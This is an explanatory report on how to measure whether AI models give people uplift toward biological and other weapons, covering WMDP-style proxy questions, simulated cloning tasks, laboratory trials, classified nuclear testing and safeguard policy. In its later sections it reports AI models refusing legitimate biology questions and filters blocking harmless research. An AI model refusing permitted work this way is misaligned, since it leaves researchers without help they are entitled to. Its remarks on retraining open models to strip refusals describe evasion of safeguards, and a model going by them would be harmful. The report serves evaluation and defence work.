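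Sharing across borders is harder. Under NTI's (2026) rules for its international working group, the group's documents may draw only on public information and general, non-operational discussion. Members can agree on how to describe a test, but they can't use those documents to compare the marking guides for their most sensitive tasks.

Developers could still publish much more about grading without revealing a hazardous answer. They could have several outside experts independently grade a random sample of answers, then report how often the experts agreed with one another and with the AI grader. Those figures would let readers judge how far to trust the score without helping an attacker.

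## Ways to test assistance without producing hazardous content

Evaluators can avoid most of this hazard by not asking a model for dangerous answers. They can use a proxy task, a harmless substitute for the hazardous one, or restrict the model's output to something useless to an attacker, such as a single letter. Both methods assume that a model's performance on the substitute test predicts whether it would help with the real task. Evaluators who don't trust that assumption can run the hazardous test itself, but only where very few people can see it.

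### Questions next to the dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 cover biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions the attacker would have to answer along the way. The project cost more than $200,000, or about $50 a question.

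The writers avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about knowledge close to them. Some questions cover precursors, such as published research that someone would build on to develop a new virus. Others cover closely related facts. For example, questions about obtaining chemicals range from innocent to very sensitive, and the writers chose ones just short of sensitive. The rest cover components. A cyberweapon needs a payload and a trigger, among other parts, and a question can cover one part without explaining how to combine them.

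The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test and gave it to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. On the public biology questions, the models scored 65.5% and 76.3%. After unlearning, which is training to remove hazardous knowledge, their scores dropped to 29.3% and 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones before and after unlearning. The team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

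This is a good check because it compares the substitute with the hazardous material. But it covers only two models, and the private questions came from the same project in the same format. It suggests that models that can answer questions about the publishable facts can also answer questions about the sensitive ones, but not that they could help anyone use those facts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points out that a fall in the score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

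Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open models on a version of their benchmark with 1,273 biology questions. Two of the four are programming models, and few people would call them a serious biological threat on this evidence.

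A low score is normally more informative, but an average can hide dangerous competence in one area. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that fails 75% of the questions on practical know-how. If its correct answers to the other 25% together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons task, the low score is falsely reassuring. Evaluators can reduce this problem by grouping questions by task and reporting a score for each. WMDP also omits some material about releasing a pathogen because it was too sensitive, so its coverage is weakest for one of the most dangerous stages.

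### Getting an answer without any writing

A tester can run WMDP without having the model write any text. After reading a question and its options, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol. The tester takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. The model has no chance to write a refusal, though refusal training could still affect the probabilities.

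Models can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They also showed three models the options without the questions. The models scored 50% to 55%, and all three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

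The researchers made a harder set by removing those 405 questions. A model they had trained scored 53% on the full set but 43% on the remaining 868 questions.

They also tried hiding the options from the model. The tester calculates how likely the model would be to write each of the four answers after the question, and picks the likeliest. Longer answers have an unfair disadvantage, because every extra word or word fragment (token) multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The calculation therefore averages over the answer's n tokens:

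score = (1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose one answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has four, each with a probability of 0.6. The shorter answer is more likely overall, with a total probability of 0.25 compared with 0.13, but the longer answer has the higher average log probability per token, at −0.51 compared with −0.69.

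O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered text about hazardous biology. The models still scored 40% to 41% on the full multiple-choice test, well above chance, but scored at about chance when the prompt left out the options. Much of their apparent remaining knowledge was probably test-taking skill.

Scoring probabilities removes nearly all the hazard from the output, but it also prevents the model from doing most of what a user would want, such as working through a problem, asking a question or putting steps in order. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which an outsider testing a commercial model may not have.

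A low score is also weak evidence about a model that can search the web. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. They argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which would limit the uplift. But the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did badly with only the internet, so access to a source doesn't ensure that a person can find and apply it.

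### Finding mistakes in harmless protocols

Error-finding tests such as ProtocolQA ask a model why an altered protocol failed, which is closer to laboratory work. For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues required each mistake to cause an unambiguous negative result, so that the question would have one clear answer. The model can answer with a sentence about a routine experiment, and the marking guide contains no hazardous information.

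These tests can also show which kinds of mistakes a model misses, because the tester knows where each mistake is. *LabCompiler* (2026) includes 2,000 altered protocols, 500 for each of four faults: a wrong material or setting, a missing step, an inconsistency between steps, and an ambiguous instruction.

*LabCompiler* adds protocols that student teams wrote for the iGEM competition, which contain real errors that experts found and corrected, to address Epoch AI's objection that planted mistakes may not resemble real ones. TroubleshootingBench uses scientists' own procedures and has 156 questions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. Only 12 experts provided the human comparison, so the benchmark's pass mark depends on the few best performers.

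Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBench-Protocol* from 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during their own work. They asked models to make suitable changes for the same purposes. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models earned 34.1% to 47.1%. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' real requests to AI agents, praises this approach because the mix of tasks comes from practice. *BenchBench-Protocol* also tests a skill a novice would need, since published instructions rarely fit a particular laboratory exactly.

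These tests require much of the judgment that experiments do, but like the virology test, they leave out noticing that something is wrong. They also leave out fixing it by hand. If every protocol contains a mistake, a model that always finds fault will score well, but in a laboratory it might lead a novice to change something that was working. Testers can check for this by including some correct protocols.

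Results from a test on ordinary failed experiments apply to hazardous ones only if diagnosing both takes the same knowledge. That is likely for general techniques that every biologist uses, but less likely for problems specific to one pathogen.

### Running the plan in a simulator

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many novices in the Active Site trial failed at cloning because their plans could never have worked. A computer can detect many such plans without laboratory work. For *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 65 harmless cloning tasks in October.

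In 50 of the tasks, the AI gets a list of available materials and a scientist's request for a particular piece of DNA. It writes a protocol from a set of 42 permitted laboratory operations, and a simulator works out what the protocol would produce. The AI passes only if every operation is valid and the result is a single product that matches a hidden target. Any route to the target counts, including those the experts didn't think of.

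The other 15 tasks start from a scientific question, and the AI has to decide which pieces of DNA the experiment needs. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, at 30.6%. The other systems got between 8.6% and 22.2%. On the 50 protocol tasks, the three best systems did much better when they had ten attempts:

| System | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
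| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 66% |

If Astra had a 27% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 96% of the tasks in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.73¹⁰). It solved only 72%, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others.

The difference between the two columns also matters for uplift. Someone who could check ten plans would often find a good one, but a novice who couldn't check them would have to choose one and try it. Sivakumar and colleagues note that mistakes in this work can take days or weeks to show up. The score for one attempt probably better predicts what such a novice would get, unless the model can reliably choose its own best plan.

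The AI systems often made the right changes to the DNA sequence but chose materials and operations that didn't work together. In one design task, 38 of the 39 submitted designs had four correctly built constructs, but none included the fifth, which the experiment needed as a control. These systems would have looked much more capable on a test of the separate steps than they did on a test of the whole plan.

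The simulator assumes that people perform every step without error. It also applies only the rules its makers gave it, so it may approve a plan that would fail in a laboratory or reject one that would sometimes work. The tasks are harmless, but if its makers added hazardous tasks and targets, an attacker could use it to check a plan for a weapon, just as they could use a marking guide.

### Letting a model direct harmless experiments

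A real laboratory can produce results that a simulator's makers didn't anticipate. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine cloning method. The model proposed 44 variations over five rounds, eight to ten per round, with no human suggestions. After each round, scientists carried out the variations and returned the measurements, and the model used the best results to plan the next round. Separately, it made 13 proposals in a single round for the later step of getting the DNA into bacteria.

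The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA. Most of that gain came from a simple change in handling at the later stage, which gave a 36-fold improvement. Five rounds of work on the earlier stage gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The earlier-stage work was more original, since OpenAI believes nobody had used its mechanism in this way. However, OpenAI doesn't expect it to compete with the standard method for most purposes.

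The scientists measured each variation only once during the search, so the best of the 44 results was probably partly luck. When they retested the top eight, many had smaller effects than before. They then repeated the winning methods three times, so the 79-fold figure is more reliable than the early results. Evaluators who stopped after the search would have overestimated what the model achieved.

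This design tests whether a model can learn from real experiments, which none of the written tests can measure. But trained scientists did the lab work, so the result is weak evidence about novices. OpenAI also reports no comparison with scientists who made the same number of attempts without a model, so the 79-fold gain measures how much the method improved, not uplift.

OpenAI chose this method partly because each experiment took only a day or two and had a clear number to improve. In a hazardous project, feedback might be slower and less informative, and each attempt could injure someone. A model that succeeds by trying dozens of variations might do much worse under those conditions.

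A robot that could do the handling would reduce the need for trained scientists. In a side experiment, a robot using an improved method from the first round got a 2.1-fold gain, close to the 2.4-fold gain people got, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI has since connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where it used a similar approach to reduce the cost of producing proteins.

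### Whether a harmless task predicts a dangerous one

Researchers can also measure uplift directly by having people attempt harmless tasks with and without AI. When OpenAI (2024) announced its partnership with Los Alamos, it described the planned laboratory tasks as a proxy for more complex ones "that pose a dual use concern". A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings showed ways that AI can help novices with complex experiments for "both beneficial and potentially malicious use". The pilot published that December, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, found a difference of one person between the groups. Nobody in it attempted a dangerous task, so the claim about malicious use rests on the untested assumption that results on harmless tasks carry over to dangerous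 ones.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, proposes a way to test how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge involved, the resources it needs and the kind of risk it poses. For many pairs of tasks, they would use these numbers to calculate how similar the two tasks are, then measure uplift on both.

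The paper works through an example in which designing a protocol for a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire dual-use materials. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which a formula converts into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)) = 0.88

The paper presents its parameters as only illustrative, but they show how easily such a calculation could give false confidence. With these parameters, a proxy with no similarity to the dangerous task would have a 68% chance of being valid.

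The definition of "valid" is also lenient. It requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, so the proxy would account for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task. Elsewhere the paper suggests that a proxy should account for more than 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The stricter standard is more sensible for safety decisions, though it would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

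A harder problem is that validating a proxy directly would require measuring uplift on the dangerous tasks, which proxies are meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that a proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks before extending the result to less similar ones. This would reveal bad proxies, but if all the tested tasks are safe, researchers still have to extrapolate to the dangerous ones.

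### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know how much AI would help someone assemble the genetic material of a dangerous virus, and they use cloning with harmless DNA as the proxy. The tasks share some features but not others:

| Feature of the hazardous task | Does the harmless task share it? | How a missing feature could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing parts and planning how to join them | Yes | |
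| Careful work with very small volumes | Yes | |
| Limited public guidance | No | Measured uplift could be too high or too low |
| Several difficult stages in a row | Only partly | Risk ratio too low |
| Safeguards that block the user's questions | No | Measured uplift too high for a public model |
| Materials that are hard to obtain | No | Too high or too low, depending on whether AI helps obtain them |

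As a hypothetical example, if 40% of the Internet-only group and 60% of the AI group succeeded at the harmless task, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the difference would be 20 percentage points.

Limited public guidance might lower the Internet-only success rate on the hazardous task to 20%. If the model learned from the same limited sources, it might be little better than a search engine, and the AI group might reach 22%. The ratio would be 1.1, so the harmless task would have exaggerated the uplift. But if the model could fill the gaps by reasoning from related work, the AI group might reach 50%, for a ratio of 2.5, and the harmless task would have understated the uplift.

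Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in a later paper of the *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* series, note that there is generally less public information about laboratory work with tightly controlled pathogens than with ordinary ones, but there can be more about their history as weapons. A model's ability with harmless organisms could therefore overstate or understate its ability with dangerous ones. SecureBio's evidence that GPT-5.5 remains knowledgeable about more worrying pathogens supports using harmless organisms as a proxy, but it is also a reason for concern about the model.

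The number of stages has a different effect. If the hazardous task has four independent stages, each with the same success rates as the harmless task, then 2.6% of people would finish without AI (0.4⁴) and 13.0% with it (0.6⁴). The harmless result would understate the ratio (1.5 instead of 5.1) and overstate the difference (20 percentage points instead of about 10).

If safeguards made the public version of the model refuse every useful question about the hazardous task, the AI group would do no better than the Internet-only group, and the true uplift ratio would be 1.

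Researchers can investigate some of these missing features safely. To learn how scarce guidance affects uplift, they could choose two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one well documented and the other obscure, and measure uplift on both. If AI helped much more with the obscure task, they would have reason to think that the routine cloning result underestimates uplift on hazardous tasks. They would still have to guess about the features that harmless tasks can't reproduce.

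### Testing the hazardous task behind closed doors

Governments and trusted contractors can test AI assistance on the dangerous subject itself, which removes most of the guesswork about whether results from a safer subject apply to the dangerous one. The best-documented case is nuclear weapons, where private companies can't legally see much of the information needed to judge an answer.

In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

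After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a low enough level of secrecy to share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations or see the agency's secrets, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

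The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. In real conversations, however, it had wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news by the time of the public announcement, which Axios covered in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025).

This arrangement produced a practical defense from a secret test without publishing anything an attacker could use, but outsiders learned little about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's accuracy but not Claude's score, the number of questions or how well people did without AI, so readers can't tell whether the agency found a serious problem.

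Ackerman and colleagues ran a contained test outside government, with 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. They supplied no reference answers with the prompts, partly to reduce the hazard. They also withheld the name of the AI model, because it refused so few prompts that publicizing its performance might have helped attackers. Fifteen experts rated the model's 942 usable answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

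Leaving out the model answers makes the prompts safer to share, but anyone who stole the experts' ratings could use them much like a marking guide. The test also needed far more expert time than a multiple-choice benchmark, because each expert reviewed roughly 200 to 400 answers.

Evaluators can limit the damage from a theft by destroying the answers, logs and graders' comments after grading. But nobody could then recheck the grades, and AISI's petunia task showed how much experts and an AI grader can disagree. A reasonable compromise would be to have a second team regrade a sample before the evaluators delete anything. Anthropic did not disclose in its announcement what the NNSA did with Claude's answers.

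A government can better protect private questions by running the model on its own secure system, where it can keep both questions and answers to itself. If evaluators instead send the questions to a company's servers, the company may keep a record of them. Evaluators can also combine public and private sets, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP. Anyone can run the public questions, and a trusted group can occasionally check whether scores on the private ones still match, since the public score is no longer a good proxy if they don't.

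Releasing only a score protects the content, but the score means little without the kind of supporting detail that the STREAM standard asks for.

### Comparing the options

| Method | Realism | Hazard | Cost | Openness to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on neighboring knowledge | Low; mostly facts | Low once experts remove sensitive items | More than $200,000 to build WMDP; little to run | High if public |
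| Scoring answer probabilities | Low; no reasoning or conversation | Very low; the model writes nothing | Very little | High for open models; otherwise needs the developer's help |
| Finding mistakes in harmless protocols | Moderate; tests judgment but not noticing or handling | Low | Expert time to write; little to run | High if public, but answers may leak into training data |
| Simulated laboratory work | Moderate; tests whole plans but not handling | Low for harmless tasks, though a simulator can check anyone's plans | Substantial to build; much less to run | High if the simulator and tasks are public |
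| Model directing harmless experiments | High for learning from results; low for novices | Low, but a better method could help anyone | Laboratory and skilled staff for every test | Moderate; other laboratories can repeat it |
| People doing harmless laboratory tasks | High for practical skill; no dangerous materials | Low to moderate | $1.9 million for the Active Site trial | Moderate; others can reanalyze the data, but repeating it is expensive |
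| Contained test of the hazardous subject | High for subject matter; usually no laboratory work | High if anything leaks | Trusted experts and secure systems | Low |

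## Using occasional trials to calibrate cheap tests

A developer can run a benchmark on every new model, but a laboratory trial takes too long and costs too much to repeat each time. SecureBio proposes using a small number of trials to find out which cheap tests track uplift, then relying on those tests between trials. It calls such a test a correlate of uplift, after the "correlates of protection" in vaccine research, which are measurements, such as antibody levels, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Regulators authorized updated COVID-19 vaccines largely on antibody measurements, without repeating the original trials. SecureBio thinks a correlate of uplift would cost about a tenth as much as a trial, and developers could use it before release.

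### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

An antibody level is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Using a surrogate can save years of waiting, but it can also lead to deaths if the surrogate predicts the outcome poorly.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some heart-rhythm drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented deaths by randomly giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It included only people whose extra beats had decreased when they first tried the drugs, so the drugs looked excellent when judged by the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

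The organizers stopped the trial of two of the drugs in 1989. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 people taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs made death about 2.4 times as likely, apparently because they could also trigger fatal rhythms. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but that didn't mean suppressing them would save lives.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter criterion for surrogates the same year. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and

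P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition because they affected survival in a way that the number of extra beats didn't capture.

### What would have to hold for a benchmark

Suppose every participant in a laboratory trial also takes a written biology test, using AI or only the internet as assigned. Here Z is access to AI, S is the participant's written score and T is success in the laboratory. This table uses invented numbers:

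| Group | Share with a high written score | Low scorers who succeed in the lab | High scorers who succeed in the lab | Everyone who succeeds in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| AI, if the criterion holds | 70% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| AI, if it fails | 70% | 10% | 15% | 13.5% |

AI raises the written scores equally in both cases. In the last row, however, many high scorers have copied answers they don't understand, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it was in the Internet-only arm. The written test in that row shows a large gain even though laboratory performance doesn't improve.

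Real results look somewhat like the last row. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct written answer by 4.16, while the Active Site trial found no significant gain in the laboratory. Comparing the two studies can't test the criterion because they involved different people and different tasks, but giving the same people both tests could.

That would still require a large trial. A small one could easily miss a difference in laboratory success between people with the same written score, and researchers might then conclude that the criterion held when they had too little data to tell.

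A benchmark run on the model alone is harder to validate. Everyone using the same model has the same benchmark score, whereas antibody levels differ between patients, so a trial of one model can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the model's other properties. Researchers have to compare several models and check that those with higher scores produce more uplift and that those with the same score produce about the same uplift.

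That second condition could fail in ordinary ways. A developer might train a model on questions similar to the benchmark's, which would raise its score without making it much more useful to a novice. Another model might give correct answers that are too long for a beginner to follow. A model could also score higher but make novices perform worse, if its few remaining mistakes were so persuasive that they stopped checking its advice.

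A test must also do more than predict who succeeds. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that Internet-only participants with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. But a reasoning test taken without AI can't measure uplift, because access to AI doesn't change how well someone does on it.

### Why one trial cannot fit a line

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark and a trial finds that it raises novices' success rate by 4 percentage points. At least three rules fit this result perfectly:

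| Assumed rule | Uplift at a score of 40% | Predicted uplift at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift doesn't depend on the score | 4 points | 4 points |
| Uplift is a tenth of the score | 4 points | 6 points |
| Each point above 36% adds a point of uplift | 4 points | 24 points |

The Active Site trial is even less informative, because participants could switch between models with different scores. Hong and colleagues also picked the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, so there was no weak model for comparison.

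Now suppose researchers run four trials over several generations of models, again with invented results:

| Trial | Benchmark score | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 points |
| 2 | 40% | 5 points |
| 3 | 50% | 11 points |
| 4 | 60% | 14 points |

The best-fitting line is:

uplift = 0.42 × score − 10.9

For a new model that scores 70%, the line predicts an uplift of 18.5 points. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 12 to 25 points, even though the four results lie almost exactly on the line.

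Real trials would be much noisier. With 75 people per arm and success rates around 10%, the standard error of the measured uplift (the typical size of its chance error) is about 5 percentage points. If all four trials had errors of that size, the 95% interval for the slope would run from −0.02 to 0.86, so the data would be compatible with no relationship. Even several small trials can't calibrate a benchmark well.

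Testing two models in each trial would help. Researchers could randomly assign participants to the internet alone, an older model or a newer one. The newer model would then be the older one in the next trial. This would show whether a change between trials came from the models or from a different group of participants, but it would need more people per trial.

### Getting more out of each trial

SecureBio suggests matching the problems participants had to benchmark questions about the same problems. If one model helps people avoid a common mistake and another doesn't, a good benchmark should show the same difference. If no existing question covers the mistake, researchers can write one. They can also look for dangerous requests that the model should have refused.

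Researchers also need to know which questions can still distinguish between models. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A common version is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Researchers learn almost nothing about which model is better from a question that is far too easy for all of them.

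Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A trial could check whether those researchers are right by testing whether models that do better on these tasks also help people avoid more failures in the laboratory.

### Putting old questions to new models

Trials produce thousands of questions from novices, which researchers can put to newer models. These questions are more realistic than ones written by experts because beginners word things vaguely and leave out details. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle such prompts much better than the 2025 models did.

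This method is much faster than a new trial, and old findings about AI need frequent checking. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a claim expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Of the 50, 22 had expired and another 17 had weakened. Most of the expired claims were about things models couldn't do, which is also the kind of finding Rodriguez and colleagues report for cloning.

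The weak point of replaying a conversation is that it keeps the person's later questions fixed, when a better answer would have changed them. Suppose a novice asks which components to use, gets a wrong answer and spends the next week asking why the experiment failed. If a newer model had answered the first question correctly, the novice wouldn't have needed to ask most of those questions.

If researchers give the newer model the whole conversation, the input includes the old model's wrong advice, which the newer model may correct or accept. If they give it only the later question, it may lack the context to answer. Either way, they don't learn what would have happened to a novice who had used the newer model from the start.

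Replaying the trial records may understate a newer model's benefit by testing it on problems that it would have prevented. It may also overstate the benefit, because few people in the trial reached the hardest stages and the records therefore contain few questions about them. A newer model might do well on everything novices asked in 2025 and still be unable to help with those stages.

A reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that the argument assumes that the old model's advice caused the failure, that the newer model would have given better advice, and that the participant would then have been more likely to succeed. The reader thought replaying could support useful case studies but probably wouldn't give a clear answer.

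Researchers can reduce the problem by replaying only the first question about a decision that has a known right answer, such as the choice of components. They could also have an AI model play the novice and ask new follow-up questions, but simulated patients were poor predictors of real users in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. A better check would be to have new novices do only the planning stage with the newer model, which would take hours instead of weeks and require no laboratory.

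### Trials twice a year

Luca Righetti of METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year at first, and more often later. Each trial would test several models together. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model between trials, and the trial results would show how far to trust those benchmarks. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and adds new models as they come out.

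The timing of trials should depend on models' scores as well as the calendar. If past trials covered models scoring from 30% to 60% and a new one scores 80%, any uplift predicted from the fitted line is a guess, because no trial has included a model scoring above 60%. A jump like that would be a good reason to start the next trial early.

Righetti's condition is that developers can reverse their release decisions, at least to a meaningful degree. If a model helps novices more than expected in a trial, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

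The wait could be longer than six months. If a model is released just after one trial begins, the next trial would start six months later and participants would need two more months to finish, so results would take eight months plus the time for analysis.

### Models that nobody can recall

Righetti's condition fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies that other people already have, and users can retrain those copies to remove refusals.

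Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model creates a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each month. If the developer fixes the problem after eight months, the total chance is about 0.8%. If the model stays in circulation for ten years, the chance is about 11%. The difference would be smaller if better models replaced this one or defenses improved, but an open release would still need stronger evidence beforehand.

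The developer could first offer the model through its own servers and release the weights only after a trial. That would delay the benefits of an open release, and the developer might lose users. Trials of closed models could also help. If a closed model with a certain benchmark score substantially helped novices in a trial, the developer of an open model approaching that score would have a warning before release. This works only if the score means the same thing for both models, which is the second condition for a good correlate.

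bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test of how useful open models already are. A molecular biologist asked several models to research a technique used in clinical metagenomics, which detects microbes by sequencing the DNA in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. The biologist gave two of the open models 85% and Opus 5 75%. This was one legitimate question with one grader, so it says little about hazardous work, but in this case a stricter closed model mainly gave the researcher a reason to use a different one.

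### How developers decide in the meantime

Developers have no calibrated benchmark yet, so they combine test results with judgment. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is about helping people with basic training make known weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is about replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out the first kind of help. Its decisions about the higher threshold are now similarly uncertain. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded in September, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in that model's system card the same month.

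In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two difficult scenarios:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
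- No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model doesn't yet replace a leading expert. The estimates of time saved are less convincing because they are opinions rather than measurements from people working without the model.

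Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. The question is fair, because the estimated time saved almost doubled from one model to the next and outsiders can't tell whether another doubling would change the decision. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually bring a sudden improvement, once someone finds a way around the failures that limit current models. He doubts that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance.

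A series of trials wouldn't fully answer this objection, because a line fitted to gradual improvements would predict another gradual improvement and could also miss a jump. Testers might get some warning by tracking the specific errors of judgment that make plans unworkable. If models stopped making them, that would be more worrying than a few extra points on an average score.

OpenAI made the equivalent decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. Its biological design tests have published pass marks, unlike Anthropic's exercise as Mowshowitz describes it, so readers can see which results would have raised concern. But no trial has shown that a model just below those marks is much safer than one just above them.

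### The cost of acting early

Righetti separates the question of when a company should start developing safeguards from the question of when they must work reliably. Starting early gives developers time to improve their filters through testing and customer feedback. Righetti also wants companies to think in advance about which trial results would require them to act.

Early safeguards mainly burden scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that its filters were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When a filter triggered, a less capable model answered instead.

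An average like that can hide a much higher rate for one group. If 3% of all sessions involved biology and the filters caught every one, the overall rate could still be below 5%. Turner (2026) warns in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real biology with the newer Fable 5.2 will probably run into its safeguards. Developers should therefore report how often they block biologists and how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

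Blocking can also be erratic. bede.im reports that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Refusals like these have the drawbacks of strict safeguards without providing much protection.

Vetting users is a way to limit how much safeguards hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This is better than giving everyone the same restrictions, but it may not help a student or a scientist working alone, and vetting could miss an insider who intends harm.

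The invented figures from the earlier discussion of trials show when acting early is worthwhile. Strict safeguards impose a loss of 10 units on society, and a dangerous model without them causes 100 units of harm. If the safeguards prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. If better filters and vetted access halve the loss to science, this threshold falls to 5%. If the loss stays at 10 units but the safeguards prevent only half the harm, because some attackers would switch to an open model, the threshold rises to 20%.

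Given these numbers, a developer that is seriously unsure whether its model is dangerous should usually apply safeguards without waiting for a trial. It should make them as narrow as it can and be willing to relax them if large trials repeatedly find little uplift.
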